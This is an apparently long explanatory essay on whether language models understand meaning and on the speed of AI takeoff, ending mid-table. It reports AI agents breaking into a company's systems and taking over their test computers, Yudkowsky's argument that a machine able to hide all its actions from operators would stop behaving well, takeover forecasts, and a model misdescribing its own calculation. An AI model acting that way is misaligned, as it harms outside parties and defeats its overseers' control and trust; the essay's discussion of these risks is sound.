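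Much of the argument depends on how meaning is defined. If meaning is a pairing with intents, and the data contain no intents, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The harder question is how much text reveals about the things people intend to talk about. This question arises in Bender and Koller's example of a model that has read all the code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, written in the programming language Java. They claimed that the model could never learn to execute a program, since it had seen no inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks stating what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller answered that the developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise unit tests. This answer is unconvincing, because a model trained to predict the text of a unit test has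 to predict the output too. Ordinary writing contains similar material, such as recipes followed by descriptions of the dish, or questions followed by answers.

If the recombination claim is right, two things should be true. A model's scores should fall when a question has no close match in the training text, and its network should contain statistics about words but nothing that corresponds to the situation the words describe. Bender, Gebru and colleagues committed themselves to the second prediction when they wrote that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Researchers already had evidence of falling scores in 2020. BERT, a language model from Google, had done unexpectedly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, BERT's score fell to chance.

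### What researchers found inside the networks

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, put a network in the octopus's position using Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip lines of each other's discs. The network, a far smaller one of the same type as GPT, received lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. It learned to produce legal moves, which could have meant either that it had picked up surface patterns in the lists or that it was keeping track of the board.

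To find out, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input and predict what is on each square. The probes recovered the board with high accuracy, but this alone was not conclusive, because a powerful probe might compute the board from a record of the moves. So the researchers altered the internal activity to match a different position. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly, which means the internal board helped determine them.

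The successful probes were non-linear, meaning that they could combine signals in complicated ways, while linear probes, which only add up weighted signals, did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the network records squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black or white. The label for a black disc therefore reverses every turn. When the researchers trained a linear probe to detect "mine" and "yours", it read the board accurately on 1,000 games that it had not been trained on. That makes it much less likely that the probe was working out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies agree that the network first updates its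 board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the analogy of a listener who cannot see your Othello game but keeps calling out legal moves. If you then discovered two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matched your board, you would conclude that the listener was following the game.

The Othello result contradicts the claim that training on form cannot produce a model of the world, at least for a board game. How far the finding extends is unclear, because a list of Othello moves fully determines the position, while a newspaper article omits nearly everything about the events it reports. A defender of the claim about meaning can also argue that the network's internal board refers to nothing outside the network. That objection raises Searle's question again, but it gives no reason to expect the network to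 make illegal moves.

Anthropic looked for similar structure in one of its commercial language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues broke down the model's activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features activate others. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which helped to produce the answer, Austin. The answer became Sacramento when the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California. This would not have happened if the model had only memorised a sentence linking Dallas to Austin, so it was combining two facts in sequence.

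The researchers also had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. By default the line ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Although it was trained to predict one word at a time, the model had chosen a rhyme in advance and written the line to end with it.

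The same work also includes findings that critics can use. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the approximate sum and separately working out the last digit, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, as schoolbooks do. Its explanation therefore imitated what people write about addition, although its calculation did not. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying results with their tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

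The strongest evidence on the critics' side comes from a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained the network until it predicted the planets' positions well, then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Their inductive bias probe gives a network a few examples from a new task and examines how it generalises from them. If the network had been using something like Newton's law, a few examples of forces should have been enough for it to predict other forces correctly. Its predictions did not follow the law, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

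The researchers also applied the method to Othello. They found that when networks trained on the game learned a new task, they tended to generalise according to which moves were legal, treating two different boards with the same legal moves as alike. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because a network can hold and use information about the whole board but rely on something cruder when it learns a new task.

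The planetary result does not show that the network merely imitates. Kepler described how planets move decades before Newton explained it, and an astronomer who used only Kepler's rules could predict positions well without knowing anything about forces. Together, the two lines of research suggest that training builds the internal structure that the prediction task rewards. Naming legal moves rewards keeping track of the board, but continuing an orbit does not reward knowing about mass and force. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their probe also did better when retrained for new tasks that relied on the same underlying facts. Critics who worry about reliability should therefore expect errors when a task depends on a distinction that training never required.

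### Apple's puzzle study

By 2025 the most capable language models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested some of them at Apple. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, became the most widely discussed attack on the idea that the models reason.

The team distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models might have seen the questions in training. There was some evidence for this in an American competition for school students, where the models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, although people had found the 2025 exam easier. So the team chose four puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules, and wrote simulators to check every move.

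| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a row that has one empty space | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Mostly from 3 pairs (11 moves) |
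| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Varied widely with the model's settings |

The researchers ran 25 attempts for each model at each level of difficulty. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with its ordinary counterpart. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, because the reasoning models often found the right answer early and then went on to explore wrong ones. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero on hard ones.

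Two further results surprised the researchers. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had plenty of room for more. The models also failed at about the same point as before when the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping included a procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity, and that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers".

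The Tower of Hanoi drew the most attention because its solutions grow so fast. To move n disks, the solver must first move the n − 1 smaller disks aside, then move the largest, then put the smaller ones back on top. The smallest number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767, but the method stays the same and no step requires ingenuity.

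### Output limits, impossible crossings and small slips

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment's design caused the collapse. He credits Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, with most of the writing. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, dismissed the comment as a joke that was "AI-generated and error-ridden". Early versions did contain errors, but readers can check its points regardless of who wrote them.

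The point about River Crossing is correct, because a boat that holds three people cannot bring six or more pairs across safely. The first version of Apple's study included such cases and counted them as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. In a revised version of Apple's study, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and three pairs can cross in a boat for two.

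Lawsen's argument about output limits is partly right. At his estimate of ten tokens per move (a token is a word or part of one), fifteen disks need about 328,000 tokens, but Apple had set a limit of 64,000. The models could not have written that answer however well they reasoned, and Apple's revised version omits every case above twelve disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested that the models had cut their answers short, and one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This does not explain many of the failures, because stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically within the first 100 for ten disks and after about 40 for eight.

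Small slips offer a better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one wrong move spoils the answer, it completes all T moves with probability pᵀ. Even a very reliable model then fails quickly as disks are added:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed (10 per move) | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
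| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

At 99% accuracy per move, the first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, roughly where Shojaee and colleagues found it for ten disks. The calculation also explains why giving the models the procedure did not help, since they were making mistakes while carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues objected that collapse persisted when they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. That rules out errors caused by random token choice, but a network can also miscalculate which token is best.

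*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle in which the disks carried random labels, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as before, in a pattern that matched a formula for how small errors accumulate. The paper attributes the collapse to those errors rather than to a failure of reasoning. The collapse was therefore real and repeatable, but it did not establish the claim implied by Apple's title, that the models' thinking was an illusion.

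In River Crossing, a model that gets 99% of moves right should complete eleven moves about nine times in ten, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong by about the fourth. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, but could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the tests included only solvable cases. These large cases need little planning, because a boat for four can repeatedly carry two complete pairs across and one pair back without separating any actor from his or her agent. Cases with small boats do need planning, and the original failure on those stands. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples with several pairs because such examples are rare on the web. This failure fits the recombination claim better than any other result in their study.

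Lawsen's other experiment asked models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks. Several succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. This is weak evidence against the recombination claim, because programming textbooks have printed the solution for decades. Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow programs for that reason. They compared tool use with Searle's Chinese room, and said that a teacher who sets an integral wants to see the student's working. Their argument is less relevant to practical work, where an employer usually wants the answer.

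Apple did not test people on the puzzles under the same conditions. Most adults would probably also make a mistake if asked to write out 1,023 moves. Many would notice and correct it, though, while the models often stuck with an early wrong answer. Marcus argues that people who master the puzzle find more robust solutions. That is plausible for the method, but it has little bearing on how accurately people can write out a long list of moves by hand.

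There is little evidence on newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and reported that complexity-induced limits persist. Comparable results are lacking for the strongest models released since. These limits seldom matter in everyday use, because current systems can write and run a program to solve the puzzle.

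### Where Bender and Marcus stand now

Bender has not changed her mind. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term.

Her forecast about the bear has failed. A current chatbot that receives A's plea will tell her to back away slowly, make herself look large and hold the sticks ready. The octopus argument can still be defended, because Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from more than text, and current models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers. But under that defence, the argument no longer applies to the chatbots people use. The prediction that training on form would produce no model of the world has also failed, at least for Othello. Bender and Koller acknowledged that a system that learned accurate translation from separate texts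 in two languages would seem to contradict them, but added that one might conclude instead that translation does not require understanding. A theory that can accommodate success in this way can no longer be used to predict what machines will be unable to do, though it still limits what they understand.

Her warning about readers has held up better. People take a model's fluent text as the considered statement of someone who stands behind it, though no one does. She and her co-authors also noted that models can repeat personal information from their training data word for word, as one would expect if the recombination claim were true. But a network can store some text verbatim and work out other answers, so an example of either does not rule out the other.

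Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues from how neural networks perform rather than from the nature of meaning. He says that they do well on material like their training data and fail outside it, and that engineers should combine them with explicit rules and conventional programs, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. He has made versions of this argument since 1998.

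Marcus set out his current view at the Royal Society in London on 2 October 2025, at an event for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. In *The Grand AGI Delusion*, he summarises the lecture's thesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at virtually any intellectual task, is not near, and that it is a huge mistake to reorganise society as if it were. The trade magazine R&D World reports that he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect, and called the money behind them a trillion-dollar bet. His examples included image generators that mislabelled the parts of an elephant and drew five hands when asked for three. He suggested building specialised systems instead, and praised AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules such as proteins.

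Examples like the elephant show that a system makes strange mistakes, but later versions often correct the ones that critics publish. A wager is more useful, and Marcus made one in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. He granted that machines had become much better at mimicry, but bet that no current system would come close to human performance on a carefully built test of comprehension. He estimated that the test would cost 25 to 50 million dollars and doubted that anyone who could afford it would pay for it.

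His record on scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data, is mixed. In March 2022 he published an essay in the magazine Nautilus titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He was wrong if he meant that progress would stall. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes leading sceptics' doubts as a hunch. But he has been right so far if he meant that size alone would not cure strange failures. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI and no ally of his, says in the R&D World article that models remain "very jagged" and still struggle with some very basic tasks. The companies have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, so no experiment has isolated the effect of size.

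He also predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint. When it was released in August 2025, many users complained, and he described it as "just okay". But a model can fall short of its publicity and still improve on its predecessor.

Marcus often cites converts as evidence. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning who had argued that general methods with more computing power always win, wrote to salute him for his criticism of language models. Yann LeCun had long been hostile to rule-based approaches, but he joined a company that appeared to combine them with neural networks. Marcus's post on the move, *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, presented it as vindication. These are informed opinions about where research should go, but they don't measure what today's models can do.

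*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus's defence of the Apple study, cites better evidence. Researchers at Tufts University had robots solve versions of the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts, against 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which neither had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded in 78% and the neural systems never finished. The hybrid also used far less energy. Three blocks take only seven moves, so small slips in a long list cannot explain the gap, though some of the failures may have come from clumsy handling of the blocks. The study supports Marcus's advice to use a planner for planning tasks. In the same post he quotes his 2025 verdict that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms", which few engineers would dispute.

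Marcus now says that the industry has taken this advice. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his claim, in an interview published on 7 November 2026, that since late 2023 companies have wrapped their models in conventional code while telling the public that they only make the models bigger. This code, which engineers call a harness, supplies the model with information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code that make up the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for businesses, recalls that until 2025 a model working through ten steps on its own would lose track of the task.

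His recommendation of a hybrid has therefore held up, if "hybrid" is understood broadly. But the columnist notes that modern systems differ from the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as rules. In a modern system, the model supplies the knowledge, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. When such a system solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, the neural network writes the program and ordinary software executes all 32,767 moves.

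## Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on sudden or gradual progress

Marcus was forecasting the pace of progress when he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Other writers had long debated whether progress would instead speed up sharply once machines could do AI research themselves. They use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, expects the takeoff to be sudden. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued, for different reasons, that it would be more gradual. All three assume that machines will eventually outperform people, and none of them thinks the speed of the takeoff depends on whether machines really understand anything.

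### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. Hanson wrote that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-written program would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

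Yudkowsky imagined a small team discovering a few key insights and writing a program that could improve its own design. The improved program would be better at finding further improvements, and within weeks or even hours it could be far ahead of everyone else. His main historical example was human evolution. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a few million years of ordinary natural selection, yet only humans build cities.

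Yudkowsky also drew an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite. As long as each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly fewer than one other atom to split, the reaction died away. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction grew by itself and doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving program might pass a similar point, where a tiny change completely alters its behaviour.

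Hanson took his examples from economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry arrived. If AI brought another change of that size, the economy could double in weeks or months. So Hanson also expected very fast growth, but he doubted that one project would capture all of it. Farmers and manufacturers had made many small improvements and copied one another's, and no single village or workshop had gained control of the world as a result.

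To make the same point, he imagined a company called UberTool, which tells investors that it will make tools for making better tools until it outgrows the rest of the economy. Most investors would refuse to fund it, because every firm already uses tools to improve tools, and each depends on thousands of others. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, tried something similar in the 1960s. His laboratory built software to make its own researchers more productive, so that they could build better software. His ideas changed office work, but the change took decades, and other companies did most of the work.

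Yudkowsky and Hanson each relied on an assumption that later evidence could undermine. Yudkowsky accepted that if AI systems with different designs could easily trade skills and knowledge, they might all improve together, with none pulling ahead. Hanson thought a capable machine would need a huge stock of knowledge and specialised tools, so his case would be weaker if a few general design ideas accounted for most of a machine's ability. Evidence since then favours Yudkowsky on this last point, because one general training method now produces systems that translate, write programs and prove theorems. But it favours Hanson on who benefits, because several companies spend billions of dollars on much the same methods and none is far ahead of the others.

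### When self-improvement speeds up and when it stalls

Self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, because the remaining improvements may become harder to find. Suppose that the first doubling of a system's research ability takes a year, and that a system with twice the ability does research twice as fast. If each doubling also takes twice as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes a year. The outcome is very different if the work grows more slowly or more quickly than that:

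| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first three doublings | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6 and 3 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 times | 12, 9 and 7 months | About 4 years |
| 2 times | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.2 times | 12, 13 and 15 months | About 16 years |
| 3 times | 12, 18 and 27 months | About 113 years |

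Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that progress would almost certainly either stall or explode, because a takeoff lasting years would need the difficulty to rise at just the right rate. The table supports him only in part. Exactly steady growth does need one particular value, but for everything between 1.5 and 2.2, a thousandfold gain takes between 4 and 16 years. That would be very fast by the standards of history and still leave people time to react. (If the first doubling took a month, though, every figure in the table would be twelve times smaller.)

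The table also leaves out work that the system can't speed up by thinking faster. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run on computers, even instant thought would only double their pace. Chip factories and power stations take years to build. These limits are close to Hanson's point about UberTool and are the main reason to doubt the fastest scenarios. Nobody knows how much research could continue without more hardware.

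### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), he proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles in a single year.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a year grows by 100%. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. So in the slow scenario, the world would see 23 years' worth of growth in four years, and even faster growth after that.

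Christiano's term "slow takeoff" has misled many readers. He argued that AI would change the world earlier, while it was still well short of its full power, and he headed one part of the essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

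The test has a weakness, because it measures growth in output and not whether any machine made a sudden leap. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this criticism, and a reply there, evidently by Christiano, offers a simple model. Suppose that human workers produce 100 units a year and that AI can replace them perfectly, so that total output is the sum of the two. The table shows what happens if AI's output triples every year and if it quadruples:

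| Year | AI output, tripling | Total | AI output, quadrupling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.8 | 101 |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 3.1 | 103 |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 12.5 | 113 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

In both cases, total output first doubles within a year between years 5 and 6. If AI's output triples each year, the total also roughly doubles over the four years before that, and a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to make the takeoff slow by Christiano's test. If AI's output quadruples each year, the total rises by only half over the same four years, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI improves at a steady rate in both cases.

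The reply adds reasons why a real takeoff might be slower than this, mainly that people and machines produce more together than separately. Even so, its author had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to a leap out of nowhere.

Kokotajlo, a forecaster writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied Christiano's test for a fast takeoff to longer periods. He looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found one probable case, around 9000 BC, when farming began, although the records are sparse. Many peoples took up farming over thousands of years, much as Hanson would expect. So a takeoff could be fast by Christiano's definition and still spread across a whole economy.

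### Would a slightly worse machine be nearly as useful?

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent machine, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already has almost as large an effect on the world. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay at length, starting with Yudkowsky's paragraph-by-paragraph comments. Yudkowsky accepted the first step but rejected the second, because an earlier machine might contain 95% of the ideas in a later one without having 95%, or even 10%, of its effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they have not built a spaceship that can get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He could not think of an earlier company that had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of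 Amazon's value. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat a champion at the board game Go, added little to existing AI techniques but was far ahead of the trend in playing strength.

He also argued that some abilities have little effect until they are complete. A machine that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave well, because they would catch it misbehaving, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its skill at hiding improved gradually.

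Christiano had answered the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution did not select for the ability to do science or build reactors, so it did nothing to make chimpanzees good at such things. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so they should find most of the useful intermediate ones. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still found a small change that opened up a huge range of abilities, so such changes must exist and AI researchers could come across one too.

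That reply shows a leap is possible, but not how likely one is when companies can sell every partial success. Language models have developed more as Christiano described. For years they have been worse than skilled people at most jobs, but useful enough that many millions of people use them. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this in 2021, when he wrote that the usual way of training neural networks leads somewhat more towards broad, shallow abilities than evolution did. But he thought deeper and more general methods might still be found before the shallow ones had much effect on the economy.

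Yudkowsky was most confident about economic output, which he expected to stay on trend until a machine powerful enough to ignore laws and markets appeared, and then "everybody falls over dead". He pointed out that companies could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would make little difference while approval and manufacture took so long. If he is right, nobody will see Christiano's four-year doubling of output, however useful AI becomes in the meantime.

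In 2020, AI Impacts reported an investigation into how often technology advances in sudden jumps. Its researchers collected nearly forty measures of progress, such as the length of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They expressed the size of each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly produced a jump of at least 100 years in some measure, including the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first nuclear weapons and a new superconductor in 1987. About a third of the measures had at least one jump that large, and about half had a jump of ten years or more.

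These proportions are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked especially for trends that people suspected of having jumps. Still, the results make it hard to rule out a jump just because progress is usually smooth. They also show that whether a jump appears can depend on the measure used. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but at first brought no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

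### The odds on an Olympiad gold medal

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on, because they disagreed most about what would happen just before the end of the world as we know it. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition in which the best school students have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems worth seven points each.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set out his and Yudkowsky's forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the competition would win gold under its time limits in any of the years from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold, though he had once worded this as the ability existing by the end of 2025. People betting on the result worried about the difference in wording.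 On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he wanted "built before the IMO" to decide it, because that was more precise.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced experimental systems that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reported that each had solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), OpenAI's model worked within the students' time limits, without the internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

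Google's result had stronger confirmation than OpenAI's. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes the president of the IMO confirming Google's score, whereas OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to mark its proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on the conditions. For example, a team that could try many times and submit only its best answers would do much better than one working under the normal rules. His warning is a good reason not to compare the two systems too closely with each other or with the students, but it gives little reason to doubt that either could solve very hard problems, since almost no student would win gold even with that help.

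The prediction market settled on yes, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. But neither system had solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's definition, so the outcome to which he had given a 4% chance did not occur. It had not occurred in 2024 either, although an earlier Google system solved that year's problem 6. Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count instead if it was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was about algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the system failed to solve problem 3.

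Yudkowsky's victory was also small by the terms they had set. He had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, which Christiano counted as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%. An event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve, so a single surprise of this kind does not discredit a forecaster's way of thinking.

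Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might move his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and that of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would learn from it that engineering effort can matter more than the smooth growth of models. But he did not think it would be much evidence about whether progress is continuous in a crowded field, because few people had been working on machines that prove theorems and there was hardly any earlier trend to extend.

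Yudkowsky emphasised that, before they arrived at the bet, he had named several things that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending 10 trillion dollars to train one model. None of those could be checked soon. After the 2025 results, a commenter admitted to having lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement. The results do bear on the older dispute with Hanson, however. Two companies with somewhat different methods got the same score at the same competition, which is hard to reconcile with one project getting far ahead of all the others.

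### What they say now

Christiano has since become much more alarmed. He ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning systems much better than people at almost everything, will arrive within a year if developers do not slow down.

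Earlier that month he had given the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the first, in which he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover is AI systems seizing control, which is different from a takeoff. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that this number is a personal judgement and that no model or past record supports it.

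His reason is the old argument about self-improvement. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he argued AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

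In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Christiano also said that reports from Anthropic and from METR, a group that tests AI systems, were consistent with the pace of progress having roughly doubled in the previous 6 to 12 months. This estimate accounted for shortages of computing power and for improvements becoming harder to find, the two things that could slow self-improvement.

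His forecast fits badly with the slow takeoff he expected in 2018. At 3% a year, world output grows by about 13% in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, output could not have doubled over a four-year period first, so the takeoff would be fast by his own test. His view of how it would happen has changed less. He still describes machines taking over more and more of the research, with visible signs of trouble along the way. Apart from the timing, thezvi finds this picture remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016.

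One of those signs came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face and also took over the computers running the test. In Christiano's account, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim for complete control. This counts against the idea that dangerous systems will hide until they are sure to win. Yudkowsky can answer that he always expected some warnings like this but doubted people would respond in time.

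Yudkowsky remains as worried as before. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The argument doesn't depend on how long a takeoff lasts, since a company that cannot control its machines is in danger whether they improve over a week or three years. Hanson has also kept his position. In a 2023 essay, he again called it unlikely that one system would improve far more than any before it, across a wide range of tasks, without its owners noticing in time to stop it.

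Younger forecasters have continued the argument. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects slower change. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both thought the difference mattered little, because even a 20% chance would justify a serious plan. Erdil's middle estimate for when all work will be automated is still 2040.

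thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but warns against treating it as the expected course. When growth is accelerating, a small error about the acceleration leads to a large error about the date. The table of doublings above works in the same way. Raising the difficulty of each step from 1.5 times the last to 2.2 times, which nobody could measure reliably today, makes the takeoff four times as long.

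### Why both sides can claim the same record

People who expect sudden change and people who expect gradual change often point to the same events. The Olympiad is a good example, because the answer depends on what one looks at:

| Measure | What happened | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Google's systems scored 28 in 2024 and 35 in 2025 | Gradual |
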